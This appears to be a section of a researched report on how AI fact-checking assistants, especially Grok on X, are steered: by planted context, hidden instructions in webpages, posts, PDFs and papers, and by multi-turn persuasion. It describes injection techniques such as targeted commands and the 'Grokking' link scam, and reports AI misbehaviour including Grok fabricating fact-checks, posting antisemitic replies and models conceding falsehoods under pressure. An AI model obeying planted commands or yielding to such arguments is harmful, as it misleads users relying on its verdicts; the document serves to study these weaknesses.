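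xAI then tried to identify the harmful lines through a series of tests, including ablations, which remove one part at a time to see what changes. In the statement that Willison copied, it blamed three. Besides the line about reflecting a post's tone and context, one told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. It singled out the line about tone as the reason why the bot had followed the thread.

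A bot with these instructions can repeat a post's claims without finding them convincing, because it copies them along with the post's tone. Czopek (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes the start of one such exchange. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg posted that the children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas were "future fascists". Grok replied with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. The troll's post had supplied both the outrage and the surname, and Grok drew the antisemitic conclusion.

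xAI's explanation shifts some of the blame for its own mistake to users. Musk went further and said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But X already had hateful threads, so they can't explain why the replies became so much worse that week. Czopek points to another change, made over the 4 July weekend, when xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. That instruction and the one about tone could each have contributed, and outsiders cannot repeat xAI's tests on the same system.

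Two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked unrelated questions about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July the content of the thread did affect Grok's replies, but only because xAI's instructions had told the bot to follow it.

### A link under a video

X lets advertisers put text, images and video in promoted posts, but not links. The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* describes how scammers got around this rule in 2025. They promoted videos with adult content as bait and hid a link in the "From:" line under the video player, which X apparently didn't scan. They then tagged Grok in a reply and asked something like "where is this video from?" Grok read the line and posted the link.

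Nati Tal of the security firm Guardio Labs named the technique "Grokking". It placed links that X would have blocked in public replies from an account that X promotes as trustworthy, under posts with up to millions of views. Some of the links led to fake CAPTCHA tests and software that steals information. Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this over a few days, and each had posted hundreds or thousands of similar messages.

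The question was neutral, and Grok accurately reported what the field contained, but it mistook text written by the advertiser for information about the video's origin. This was not steering in the strict sense, because nobody asked for a verdict, but the same weakness could affect a fact-check. If the "From:" line under an old clip named a news agency and yesterday's date, a bot that relied on the line would confirm both, and readers who hadn't noticed the line would not know where the answer came from.

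### Community Notes, approved and proposed

Supplied text can also correct a verdict. DFRLab collected Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, at the start of the war between Israel and Iran, and found roughly 130,000 about the conflict. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification. To check Grok's consistency, the researchers followed its replies about a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, viewed more than 6.8 million times.

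The man who posted the video insisted that it was real and dared people to check it with Grok, but Grok contradicted him when he asked it. Other users kept asking, and Grok answered 312 times in all, sometimes switching from denial to confirmation within the same minute. In some replies it reported the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the footage, but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

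A screenshot shows the note under the post at 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic, and its accuracy improved, though a few replies still called the footage real. This was not a controlled experiment, since news reports were also accumulating that day, but the timing and the citations leave little doubt that the note changed the answers.

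True context misled Grok about another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok cited accurate reports from CNN, CBS News and Newsweek about Iranian strikes and concluded that the footage appeared real. Those reports would have existed whether or not anyone had faked a video, so they were almost no evidence of whether this one was real (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio was close to 1).

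Four months later, Grok apparently relied on a note that X had not approved. On 18 October 2025, the US news channel MSNBC showed aerial video of a large crowd at a Boston "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration. A proposed Community Note on X said the video came from a 2017 protest. Lead Stories' *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017* (2025) reproduces the draft, with its label "Not shown on X. Needs ratings".

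The footage was real. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had broadcast it at about 11:35 that morning, and four Boston stations had shown similar views. Grok still repeatedly told users that the footage dated from 2017. The Alaska Current (2025) quotes BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, as saying that the claim "appears to have been sourced from" the unapproved note. BBC Verify inferred this from the resemblance between the claim and the note, and Grok might have picked up the date from users' posts instead.

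The draft looked well supported because it linked to Wikipedia, Reuters and USA Today, but according to BBC Verify none of its links backed the claim about the footage. It also conceded that the real rally had been large, which made it sound fair. Grok went beyond the draft by citing "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025). The article also reports that Grok gave the correct date two days later.

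CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identifies the note's writer as Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the AI bots that X had allowed to propose notes since that September. There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive, and the bot later corrected itself. Its error reached the public through screenshots of the draft and through Grok's replies. Supporters of President Trump shared the two together as proof that the protesters had lied. If Grok did copy the note, its agreement added no evidence for the claim.

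X normally prevents this kind of error by hiding a note until people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. An assistant that reads the drafts bypasses that check, and it would often encounter them. Wack and Warren found that contributors had written notes on 4,565 of the posts that users asked Grok to verify, but X displayed a note on only 968. On 45.5% of the 4,565 posts, or about 2,080, the first note was already there when the first user asked Grok. That is more than twice the 968 with a displayed note, so a note that existed at the first request was more likely to be a draft than an approved correction.

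## Hidden instructions in webpages and posts

A draft note or forged council minute changes a verdict only if the assistant believes it. Whoever writes a page or post can also try to skip that step with an embedded instruction, a command that tells the assistant what to answer. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never has to talk to the assistant. The user asks an innocent question, and the assistant reads the command in a page, post or image it opens to reply.

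Unlike planted context, a hidden instruction gives an AI assistant no reason to believe the claim it is told to report. For example, a line on a council page might ask assistants to report that the mayor cancelled her flood-defence budget. The attacker doesn't need a plausible forgery and can reuse the same wording for any claim. But the instruction is also easier to discredit, because an assistant that notices it has good grounds to distrust the whole page, whereas a careful forgery may contain nothing suspicious.

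Planted context and embedded instructions also need different defenses. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends that AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools) guard against false content as fact-checkers do, by looking for further evidence and consulting databases of published fact-checks. This helps an assistant that is weighing a claim, but it helps much less if the assistant has already accepted an instruction about what to conclude.

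### Why a model may obey what it reads

A model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, traces the problem to this sequence, because nothing in it reliably separates the developer's instructions from everything else. Developers insert labels that mark where the system prompt ends and where a search result begins, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. But the labels are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to respect them, so it usually does but not always.

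Ordinary software can avoid treating data as commands. For example, a database can accept a customer's name in a field that it never runs as a command, but a language model has no such field for the text it reads.

Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. Someone who uploads a tax form, for example, wants the assistant to follow the printed directions. The model has to judge which instructions the user would endorse, and it can get this wrong even when it notices something odd.

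Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. Two versions of the quiz looked identical on the page, but one contained an extra problem that only software could read. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. This was arguably reasonable, since the problem was harmless and looked like part of the quiz. The result is still a warning that an assistant may notice a hidden request without refusing it.

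An assistant and a person may read different versions of the same page. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections that gave the price of a subscription as £52. The page also contained six hidden instructions for AI assistants, one of which asked them to say that the subscription was free. Four of the six reached the model as ordinary text, like the collection days. A visitor who opened the page to check an assistant's answer would have seen only the £52 price.

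### Strangers' posts and Grok

An assistant that searches X while answering is badly exposed to hidden instructions, because any user can write the posts it reads. Willison (2025), in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, called this one of the most hostile environments imaginable for such attacks. A planted post competes with thousands of others on a well-covered story, but it may be one of a handful of matches for a rumour that is an hour old.

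In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* (December 2024), the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Grok would follow commands in other people's material. When he asked it to analyse another user's post, Grok printed the text and emoji that the post's author had specified instead of summarising the post. He got similar results with an image and a PDF file.

One of these tests produced false answers to a factual question. xAI had recently begun to add the user's name, X handle and region to Grok's context, so a command could apply to only some readers. Rehberger put such commands in a PDF about Einstein. In his example, a reader called Mike asks for a summary, and Grok correctly tells him that Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany. When Rehberger asked about the same file, Grok told him that Einstein was born in Seattle and had said the Earth was flat. It did not follow the commands aimed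 at Elon Musk and at users in Canada.

In this scenario, the attacker controls one document, and only the chosen reader's answer changes. The error is hard to catch because a friend who tries to reproduce it, or a researcher auditing the assistant from another account, gets the correct answer. Willison, who wrote about the findings at the time, identified this targeting as the new element. However, Rehberger demonstrated that the attack was possible without giving a success rate, and the user had to give Grok the document.

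Two months later, Fabian Stelzer found that Grok could follow a planted command even if the user didn't direct it to the post. According to Willison, Stelzer posted a command on X along with an invented word. Anyone who then used that word in a question to Grok 3 received a haiku praising an AI product. Grok apparently searched for relevant posts before every reply, and the invented word led it to Stelzer's.

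Stelzer controlled only one public post, and it determined Grok 3's whole reply. The invented word made this unusually easy, because hardly any other post could have contained it. A question about a real mayor would bring up many posts, most of them without commands. The demonstration is good evidence that commands in a stranger's post could control Grok 3's reply, but not that they usually would.

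### What xAI has fixed

xAI questioned Rehberger about his reports for several weeks and then closed all of them as "Informational". A day or two after he published, the company changed how Grok's app loaded outside images, so that a hijacked reply could no longer send the user's name and chat history with the first image request. This limited one way of leaking private data. Rehberger reported no change that stopped Grok from following commands in posts and files.

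In August, Ars Technica (2026) reported that another team had used hidden instructions to make Grok reveal users' chats and other personal information, and that the attack still worked although xAI had known about it since June. There is no clear public evidence, however, on whether a planted post can still change a verdict from the @grok bot.

xAI's own figures don't settle the matter either. AgentDojo is a benchmark that plants commands in the material an AI agent reads while doing a task. The two versions of Grok 4.1 followed 1% and 5% of them in November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports 33%. The newer model may be easier to command, or xAI may have made the test harder, and the two cards don't show which. Either way, an assistant that obeys a third of the planted commands in a test does not have a reliable defence against them.

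For Grok 4.6, released in August, xAI published tests of jailbreaks (users' attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help) but no test of embedded instructions. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that the company's new safeguards for the September model did well at blocking malicious requests about biology and cybersecurity. Both sets of tests concern what users ask for, but someone checking a rumour asks for nothing forbidden, and the danger comes from a third party who hides instructions in a webpage or post.

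### Hidden text and false answers

Demonstrations of hidden instructions on search assistants predate Grok's bot. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed in March 2023 that hidden text on personal webpages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information.

The Guardian later ran a test closer to a fact-check, which heise describes in *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*. The newspaper built a website that looked like a page of product reviews and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there. ChatGPT's answers matched the fake reviews. The Guardian then tried pages with negative ratings and a hidden request to rate the product only positively, and ChatGPT followed the request.

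This comparison separates the two kinds of steering well, because ChatGPT drew a sensible conclusion from bad evidence when given only the fake reviews, but contradicted the evidence in front of it when given the hidden request. However, the newspaper had directed ChatGPT to a page the newspaper controlled, with no independent reviews to compare. A person asking about a news story would usually get pages from several publishers.

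*Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) tested models on simple true-or-false and multiple-choice questions in PDF files that also contained hidden text naming a wrong answer. In some cases the models consistently gave that answer, although they probably had the knowledge to answer correctly. This is the nearest published equivalent to steering a verdict, but the question and the hidden command were in the same file, so a model might reasonably have taken the command as a note from the person who set the question. On X, the question and the post usually have different authors.

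### Requests for praise from AI reviewers

The best-documented attempts to change an AI's judgement outside the laboratory come from science. Peer reviewers, who advise journals and conferences on whether to publish a paper, increasingly use AI to read submissions. In 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted before review) containing hidden requests for a positive review. Some also asked the AI not to mention any faults, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* counts 18 such papers.

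Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, notes that some commentators defended the practice as "self-defense" against reviewers who let AI do their work. The excuse is weak because an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have planted a harmless phrase that didn't affect the score.

Like AI fact-checkers, AI reviewers read material written by someone with a stake in the outcome and give a judgement that other people may rely on. Experiments on AI reviewers are therefore useful, provided that they also measure the judgement without the hidden request. Keuper tested a wide range of models on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Very simple requests produced acceptance rates of up to 100%. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without any such request, so a request could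 raise their acceptance rates by less than 5 percentage points.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) found the same problem when it tested hidden requests that real authors had used. The researchers had GPT-4o review two papers with and without the requests, and repeated the test five times. The average ratings were already 8.3 and 8 without the requests, so the researchers couldn't attribute the glowing reviews to the request for praise. GPT-4o ignored the request to leave out negative points. The authors in the Nikkei story may have gained little from their hidden requests.

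Other requests worked. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that general requests for praise raised ratings only modestly, but a request for the top score got a 10 from GPT-5-mini in 30% of cases. GPT-5-mini normally avoids extreme scores, so its usual scoring doesn't explain these 10s. The older GPT-4o-mini gave a 10 to nearly 57% of papers. When the hidden text asked for fewer criticisms, GPT-5-mini listed only one weakness in 30% of reviews, and GPT-4o-mini did so in up to 81%.

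The effect of hidden instructions also depends on what the user asks for. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* found that hidden requests made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. The usual bare request to Grok gives the model a clear task but doesn't tell it to be suspicious of the post.

Keeping the original text from the model that writes the final answer may also help. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers containing manipulations that human reviewers couldn't see. In one system, a final reviewer combined earlier reviews without receiving the hidden instruction, and the manipulation had only a mild effect by one of two ways of scoring the system's reviews. The researchers suggest that the final reviewer may be one reason. In xAI's published design from May 2025, the model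 that wrote Grok's public reply likewise received an analysis instead of the original posts. A command in those posts could still have distorted the analysis, and the last model would have had no original text to check it against.

### Resistance rates in 2026

Most current figures come from tests of AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* give Anthropic's. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, includes some older and smaller models.

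| Test | Model | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest rate) | 0.5% | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest rate) | 8.5% | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
| OpenAI's tests with commands in content | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8% | TechRepublic |
| Browser tests without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
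| Browser tests with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Browser tests in Anthropic's own software | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | The Decoder |
| Mixed agent tasks without added defences | Average of all models | 19.6% | *INFUSE* |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the testers used different attacks and tasks. The two figures for Opus 4.8 are comparable, and they show that much of the protection came from safeguards added to the model. A rate measured on a bare model is therefore a poor guide to how a finished product will do, and vice versa. In OpenAI's tests, commands hidden in content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 times as often as direct attacks from the user, which succeeded 0.05% of the time.

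Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of these attacks. The leading companies have made quick progress, but The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded last December that the problem may never be fully solved.

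None of these rates measures how often a hidden command produces a false verdict. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the scenarios in Gray Swan's public competitions try to make agents do irreversible damage, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. Developers have strong reasons to train models against such commands. A command to call a claim true leads to no suspicious action, so a model may be less likely to reject it, much as Howard's assistants would solve an extra algebra problem. But a command to answer "true" regardless also conflicts with the user's plain request to check the claim. I expect the lack of a suspicious action to matter more for weaker models, but no published test settles this.

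An attacker's chance of changing an answer also depends on whether the command reaches the model. If a planted post is in the context for one in ten questions about a rumour, and the model follows its command 4% of the time, the attacker changes 4 answers in every 1,000. If the command is in the post that people are asking about, it is always in the context, and the attacker changes 40 in every 1,000. Both rates are much lower than some of Grok's error rates without any hidden command, such as the 31% of early replies that accepted the fake airport video.

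A failed attack can still make an answer worse. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% when the material contained commands, as judged by another language model. Some of that drop comes from runs in which the attack succeeded, and some may come from the commands distracting the model.

### Few known cases involving fact-checks

Outside demonstrations, people seem to use hidden commands mainly for direct gain. The scientists who asked for praise wanted their papers accepted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to trick AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails found by the security company Barracuda that tried to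 manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

None of these cases involves someone who asked whether a claim was true and got the wrong verdict because of a hidden command. The public "Grokking" scam came close, but the scammers put a link where Grok would report it and included no instructions. Research on attacking AI fact-checkers has also relied on false evidence. *Fact2Fiction* (2025), for example, generates documents that support or refute a claim, depending on which verdict the attacker wants.

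One likely reason is that easier methods exist. Anyone who wants Grok to endorse a rumour can, without technical skill, ask a loaded question or post a false report in the thread. People may also miss some cases because a reader who sees a wrong verdict has little reason to suspect a hidden command. Most of Grok's answers give no source, so few readers could find the page that contained the command.

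## Persuasion over several turns

Many people steer an assistant by arguing with it openly rather than by hiding a command. The assistant first answers correctly, and the user then argues, repeats a false claim, cites an authority or appeals to emotion until the assistant agrees.

Suppose Grok has said that a mayor did not cancel her city's flood-defence budget. The user replies that everyone at the council knows she did, then that a professor of public finance has confirmed it, then that families by the river are too frightened to sleep. If Grok now says that she cancelled the budget, the user has steered it without providing any document, vote or figure to check.

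Grok kept its verdict when David Freeman argued with it about the 2020 election, but few subjects are as well documented. Experiments better show how often models resist such arguments, because researchers can start with questions a model has just answered correctly and count how many answers become wrong.

### Agreeing in words and changing the answer

A model that writes "you're right, I apologise" may still answer correctly if someone asks it the question again. Researchers therefore repeat the original question after each of the user's messages. They leave this check out of the conversation history so that it can't affect later replies.

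Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, found that in 26% to 46% of conversations, depending on the set of questions, ChatGPT agreed with the user's falsehood at least once while still passing the check. They use "sycophancy" only for this mismatch, and they often saw it shortly before the model's answer changed as well. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, warn that the reverse can also happen, with a model rejecting an argument in its reply and then answering the question wrongly.

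Readers on X see only the reply, so a public concession counts as a steered verdict even if the model would have kept its original verdict in a hidden check. Experiments that measure only changes in the hidden answer therefore understate how often a user who argues gets a concession to screenshot.

A language model does not learn from a conversation while it is happening, so a user's arguments can influence its answers only while they are in the context. The same question in a new thread should get the original verdict again, apart from random variation. But someone who asks Grok later in the same thread may get the changed verdict, because the context can include the earlier argument.

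This helps to settle an ambiguity in the 2026 study. Its main text describes the check only as separate from the conversation history, while according to an appendix, the check repeated the question without the persuasive context. If the appendix were correct, the arguments could not have influenced the check, and few answers would have changed. But one model changed more than 95% of its answers, so the arguments were almost certainly still in its context.

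### The Farm study

Xu and colleagues built a dataset called Farm, short for "Fact to Misinform". They took 1,500 simple questions that GPT-4 could answer, 500 from each of three existing collections, and made them multiple-choice with a "don't know" option. For each question, GPT-4 then wrote a short false statement and three supporting messages in each of three styles.

One question asked who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The correct answer is Jonah, but the false statement named Noah. The logical appeal used an invented palaeontological finding that the only whale able to swallow a man had died out before Jonah's time. The credibility appeal came from a supposed lifelong scholar of Hebrew, Aramaic and Greek, and the emotional appeal emphasized the wonder of a man surviving both the flood and the whale.

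Each conversation lasted up to four turns. The user first made the false statement on its own, then sent three messages in one style. In a fourth version, the user kept repeating the statement. The conversation stopped as soon as the model failed the check.

Within four turns, GPT-4 abandoned 20.7% of its correct answers, ChatGPT 50.1%, and Llama-2-7B, the most easily persuaded of the five models, 78.2%. Logical appeals were the most effective in 15 of the 20 pairings of a model with a question set, and credibility appeals in the other five. The logical appeals consisted largely of made-up facts, so the result shows how readily the models accept false claims presented as logical arguments.

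Some of these flips were chance. Xu and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly, yet it scored only 95.4% on the opening check, before any arguments. That check ran at a slightly higher randomness setting. A random slip on any of the four later checks would have ended the conversation and counted as successful persuasion. The study had no control conversations without arguments to measure this effect. Chance could account for a noticeable part of GPT-4's 20.7%, but hardly for Llama-2's 78.2%.

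Developers have long since replaced all five models, but researchers still use the questions. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), for example, turns them into a test in which each persuasive message contains a particular logical fallacy.

### Six models and seven strategies

Huang and colleagues extended this design in January 2026. They tested GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Meta's Llama, Mistral 7B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The 1,236 yes/no questions covered general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, and GPT-4o also wrote the false arguments.

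Huang and colleagues used the same four appeals as Farm (repetition, logic, credibility and emotion) and combined each with seven strategies, for a total of 28 kinds of conversation. For three of the models, the table shows the share of correct answers on general facts that they abandoned within four turns, averaged over the four appeals.

| Strategy | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
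| Baseline: the appeals alone | 16.0% | 54.7% | 91.1% |
| The persuader belongs to the model's own group | 14.1% | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| The persuader is a supervisor | 17.5% | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| Polite wording | 20.4% | 57.6% | 78.3% |
| Added statistics | 17.4% | 56.9% | 76.1% |
| The model has low self-esteem | 35.5% | 58.5% | 88.9% |
| The model has a set level of confirmation bias | 14.7% | 49.9% | 88.2% |

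Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem more than doubled its flip rate. However, the researchers put that description, like the one for confirmation bias, in the system prompt, which someone arguing on X can't edit. Of the strategies an outsider could use, polite wording worked best on GPT-4o-mini, but it raised the flip rate by only about 4 percentage points.

None of the strategies worked on every model, so a user has little reason to expect a strategy that works on one assistant to work on another. Posing as a supervisor raised Llama's flip rate by 14 points and lowered Mistral's by 18. Combining the most effective strategies brought GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on general facts to about 51%, but flipped Mistral less often than the best single strategy did.

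The differences between models were much larger. These are the flip rates for the appeals alone:

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 57.1% | 11.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 71.2% | 38.9% | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 87.3% | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 54.5% | 80.3% |
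| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% | 96.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that size does not guarantee resistance, since the smaller Qwen did better on average than one ten times as large. Most of that gap comes from the hateful posts, where the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. On general facts, the category closest to fact-checking, the larger Qwen did slightly better, and its lead is clearer in another table, where its flip rate is 28.5%. GPT-4o-mini's lead may come partly from the selection of questions that GPT-4o is sure of, because a model from the same company is likely to know those answers too.

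Every model dropped its correct answers at a higher rate on medical questions than on general facts. For GPT-4o-mini, the medical rate was more than three times the general one. Models seem easier to argue out of correct answers on specialised topics, much as they are easier to mislead with loaded questions about obscure facts.

### Asking for a confidence score

People who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. Huang and colleagues tested whether models do the same by asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. In 12 of the 18 pairings of model and question set, the models became easier to persuade on average.

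On general facts, the confidence score made little difference to GPT-4o-mini when it faced the appeals alone. But when the persuader also posed as a supervisor, the model gave up about 60% of its right answers with the score, compared with 17.5% without it. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with the score even under the plain appeals, giving up 71.2% of its right answers instead of 54.7%. Mistral did much better, giving up 54.8% instead of 91.1%. An operator who adds a confidence score to make a bot more careful could therefore make it easier to persuade, and would have to test that bot to find out.

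Confidence scores fell before models changed their answers, which might let an operator spot trouble early. But in conversations that ended with a changed answer, the scores started at an average of 4.2 out of 5, so the starting score was of little use as a warning. In the smaller Qwen model, answers that stayed the same had started with lower confidence than those that changed.

### When models give way

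A small chance of giving way at each turn adds up over a conversation. If an assistant has a 5% chance of giving way per turn, and the turns are independent, the chance that it gives way at some point is 18.5% over four turns (1 − 0.95⁴) and 64% over 20.

Independence means here that an assistant that has survived three turns is as likely to fall at the fourth as it was at the first. Huang and colleagues counted when each model gave way in 19,075 conversations in which the models also stated their confidence. Dividing the number that fell at each turn by the number still holding out gives the chance per turn:

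| Turn | Still holding out at the start | Gave way | Chance per turn, all models | Chance per turn, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,075 | 7,936 | 41.6% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 11,139 | 3,773 | 33.9% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 7,366 | 760 | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 6,606 | 370 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The turns are clearly not independent. If every later turn were like the first, 88% of the conversations would end in a wrong answer, but only 67% did. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 24%, but the actual figure was 35%. GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable at the second turn, probably because the first turn contained only the false claim and the first real argument came afterwards.

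One likely reason for the later decline is that the answers that are easiest to change do so first. Suppose that half of an assistant's right answers have a 10% chance of changing at each turn and the other half never change. The average chance at the first turn is still 5%, and the total over four turns is 17%, close to the independent figure. Over 20 turns the total is 44% instead of 64%, and it can never exceed 50%.

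A model may also become more confident in an answer by defending it. Xu and colleagues tracked the confidence of two small models and found that several turns of persuasion lowered it for some of the answers the models kept, but left it higher for others than it had been after one turn. The counts by turn can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a user whose first few messages have failed is unlikely to succeed by sending more like them.

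Repeating a single falsehood shows the same pattern. GPT-4 abandoned between 1.4 and 2 times as many answers after the falsehood was stated four times as after it was stated once. If each statement had a small, independent chance of changing an answer, four statements would have changed nearly four times as many answers as one.

### Debates with real people

The messages in these experiments were scripted, so they didn't adapt to the model's replies as a person's arguments would. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 contested topics, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. They instructed GPT-4o to argue for the side the participant opposed.

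One group read a fixed statement of the opposing view. The other two groups debated with the chatbot for at least ten minutes, and in one of these groups the chatbot had personal information about the participant. The researchers measured everyone's opinion on a five-point scale before and after, and had the chatbot rate its own position after the debate.

Participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points after a debate with the standard chatbot and 0.75 points after only reading a statement, a difference that chance could easily explain. The standard chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points and the personalised chatbot's by 1.48. The average distance between participants and the standard chatbot roughly halved, from 3.46 points to 1.71. The chatbot's position usually moved towards neutral without changing sides.

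Logical appeals were the participants' most common strategy, and 41% of them came just before a change in the chatbot's position. The rate was 40% for both emotional appeals and personal stories. People evidently prefer to reason with a chatbot, but these figures don't show that reasoning changes its position more often than a story does. The figures are also rough, because GPT-4.1 sorted the messages into strategies, and only 73% of its labels were correct in a sample that a person reviewed.

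Both people and the chatbot changed position less often as the debates went on, which fits the counts by turn. Participants also underestimated how far the chatbot had moved towards them. In a public thread, this could make a reply that mostly reflects the user's persistence look like independent agreement.

The study is weaker evidence about whether chatbots can be persuaded on questions of fact, because none of its topics had a right answer and the chatbot was defending a position assigned by its instructions. Softening a one-sided case for or against compulsory community service after hearing a volunteer's experience may even improve the chatbot's answer, which can't be true of conceding that the Earth is flat.

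### Newer models and sceptical arguments

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make models abandon five basic facts by claiming that the Earth is flat, the Moon landings were fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain and 2 + 2 = 5. They compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors from February 2026.

In five separate runs, each model received the same 20 messages in the same order. None offered evidence about the claim. Some appealed to friendship or trust, some argued that a language model can't really know anything, and others used the model's earlier concessions against it.

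The October models usually gave in within three to eight turns. DeepSeek's reasoning model said the Earth was flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". After a similar appeal to trust, GPT-4o explained how the Sun circles above a flat Earth.

The February models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, mostly resisted personal appeals. Some pointed out the contradiction the user was trying to create and stood by the fact even when the user threatened to end the conversation. The models were still vulnerable to philosophical doubt. A model would concede that its confidence was only a product of patterns in its training data, then accept that this applied to the fact in question, and finally withdraw the fact.

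Sokol and colleagues eventually found a way to sway every model, but their method can't show how often this would happen. They counted a success if a model either endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any one of five runs. A model that answered correctly in four runs and expressed doubt in the fifth would therefore get the same result as one that said the Earth was flat in all five.

The sceptical argument "You only know what your training told you" should not change a verdict, because it applies equally to true and false claims and so leaves the probability of any given claim unchanged. An assistant can accept the philosophical point and still say that the Earth is round. If it retreats to "I can't be certain", a conspiracy theorist can quote that answer almost as effectively as agreement.

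### The case for changing one's mind

A fact-checker that never changed its answers would also be a bad one. Grok's replies about the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport became more accurate after a Community Note appeared, which could not have happened if it had always kept its first answer. Sokol and colleagues distinguish basic convictions, such as that the Earth is round, from everyday beliefs, such as where a friend lives. People revise everyday beliefs when they are told something new, such as that the friend has moved, and most beliefs about breaking news are of this kind.

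The Farm study and its 2026 successor count only right answers that turn wrong, so they can't show whether a model also resists true corrections. This matters for the remedy Huang and colleagues tried, which was to train GPT-4o-mini on 400 examples. The replies in those examples named the persuader's tactic and ended by restating the original answer. The trained model kept 98.6% of its right answers under pressure. The researchers confirmed that it retained most of its factual knowledge, but not that it would accept a true correction, so it may have learned either to judge arguments or merely to dismiss them.

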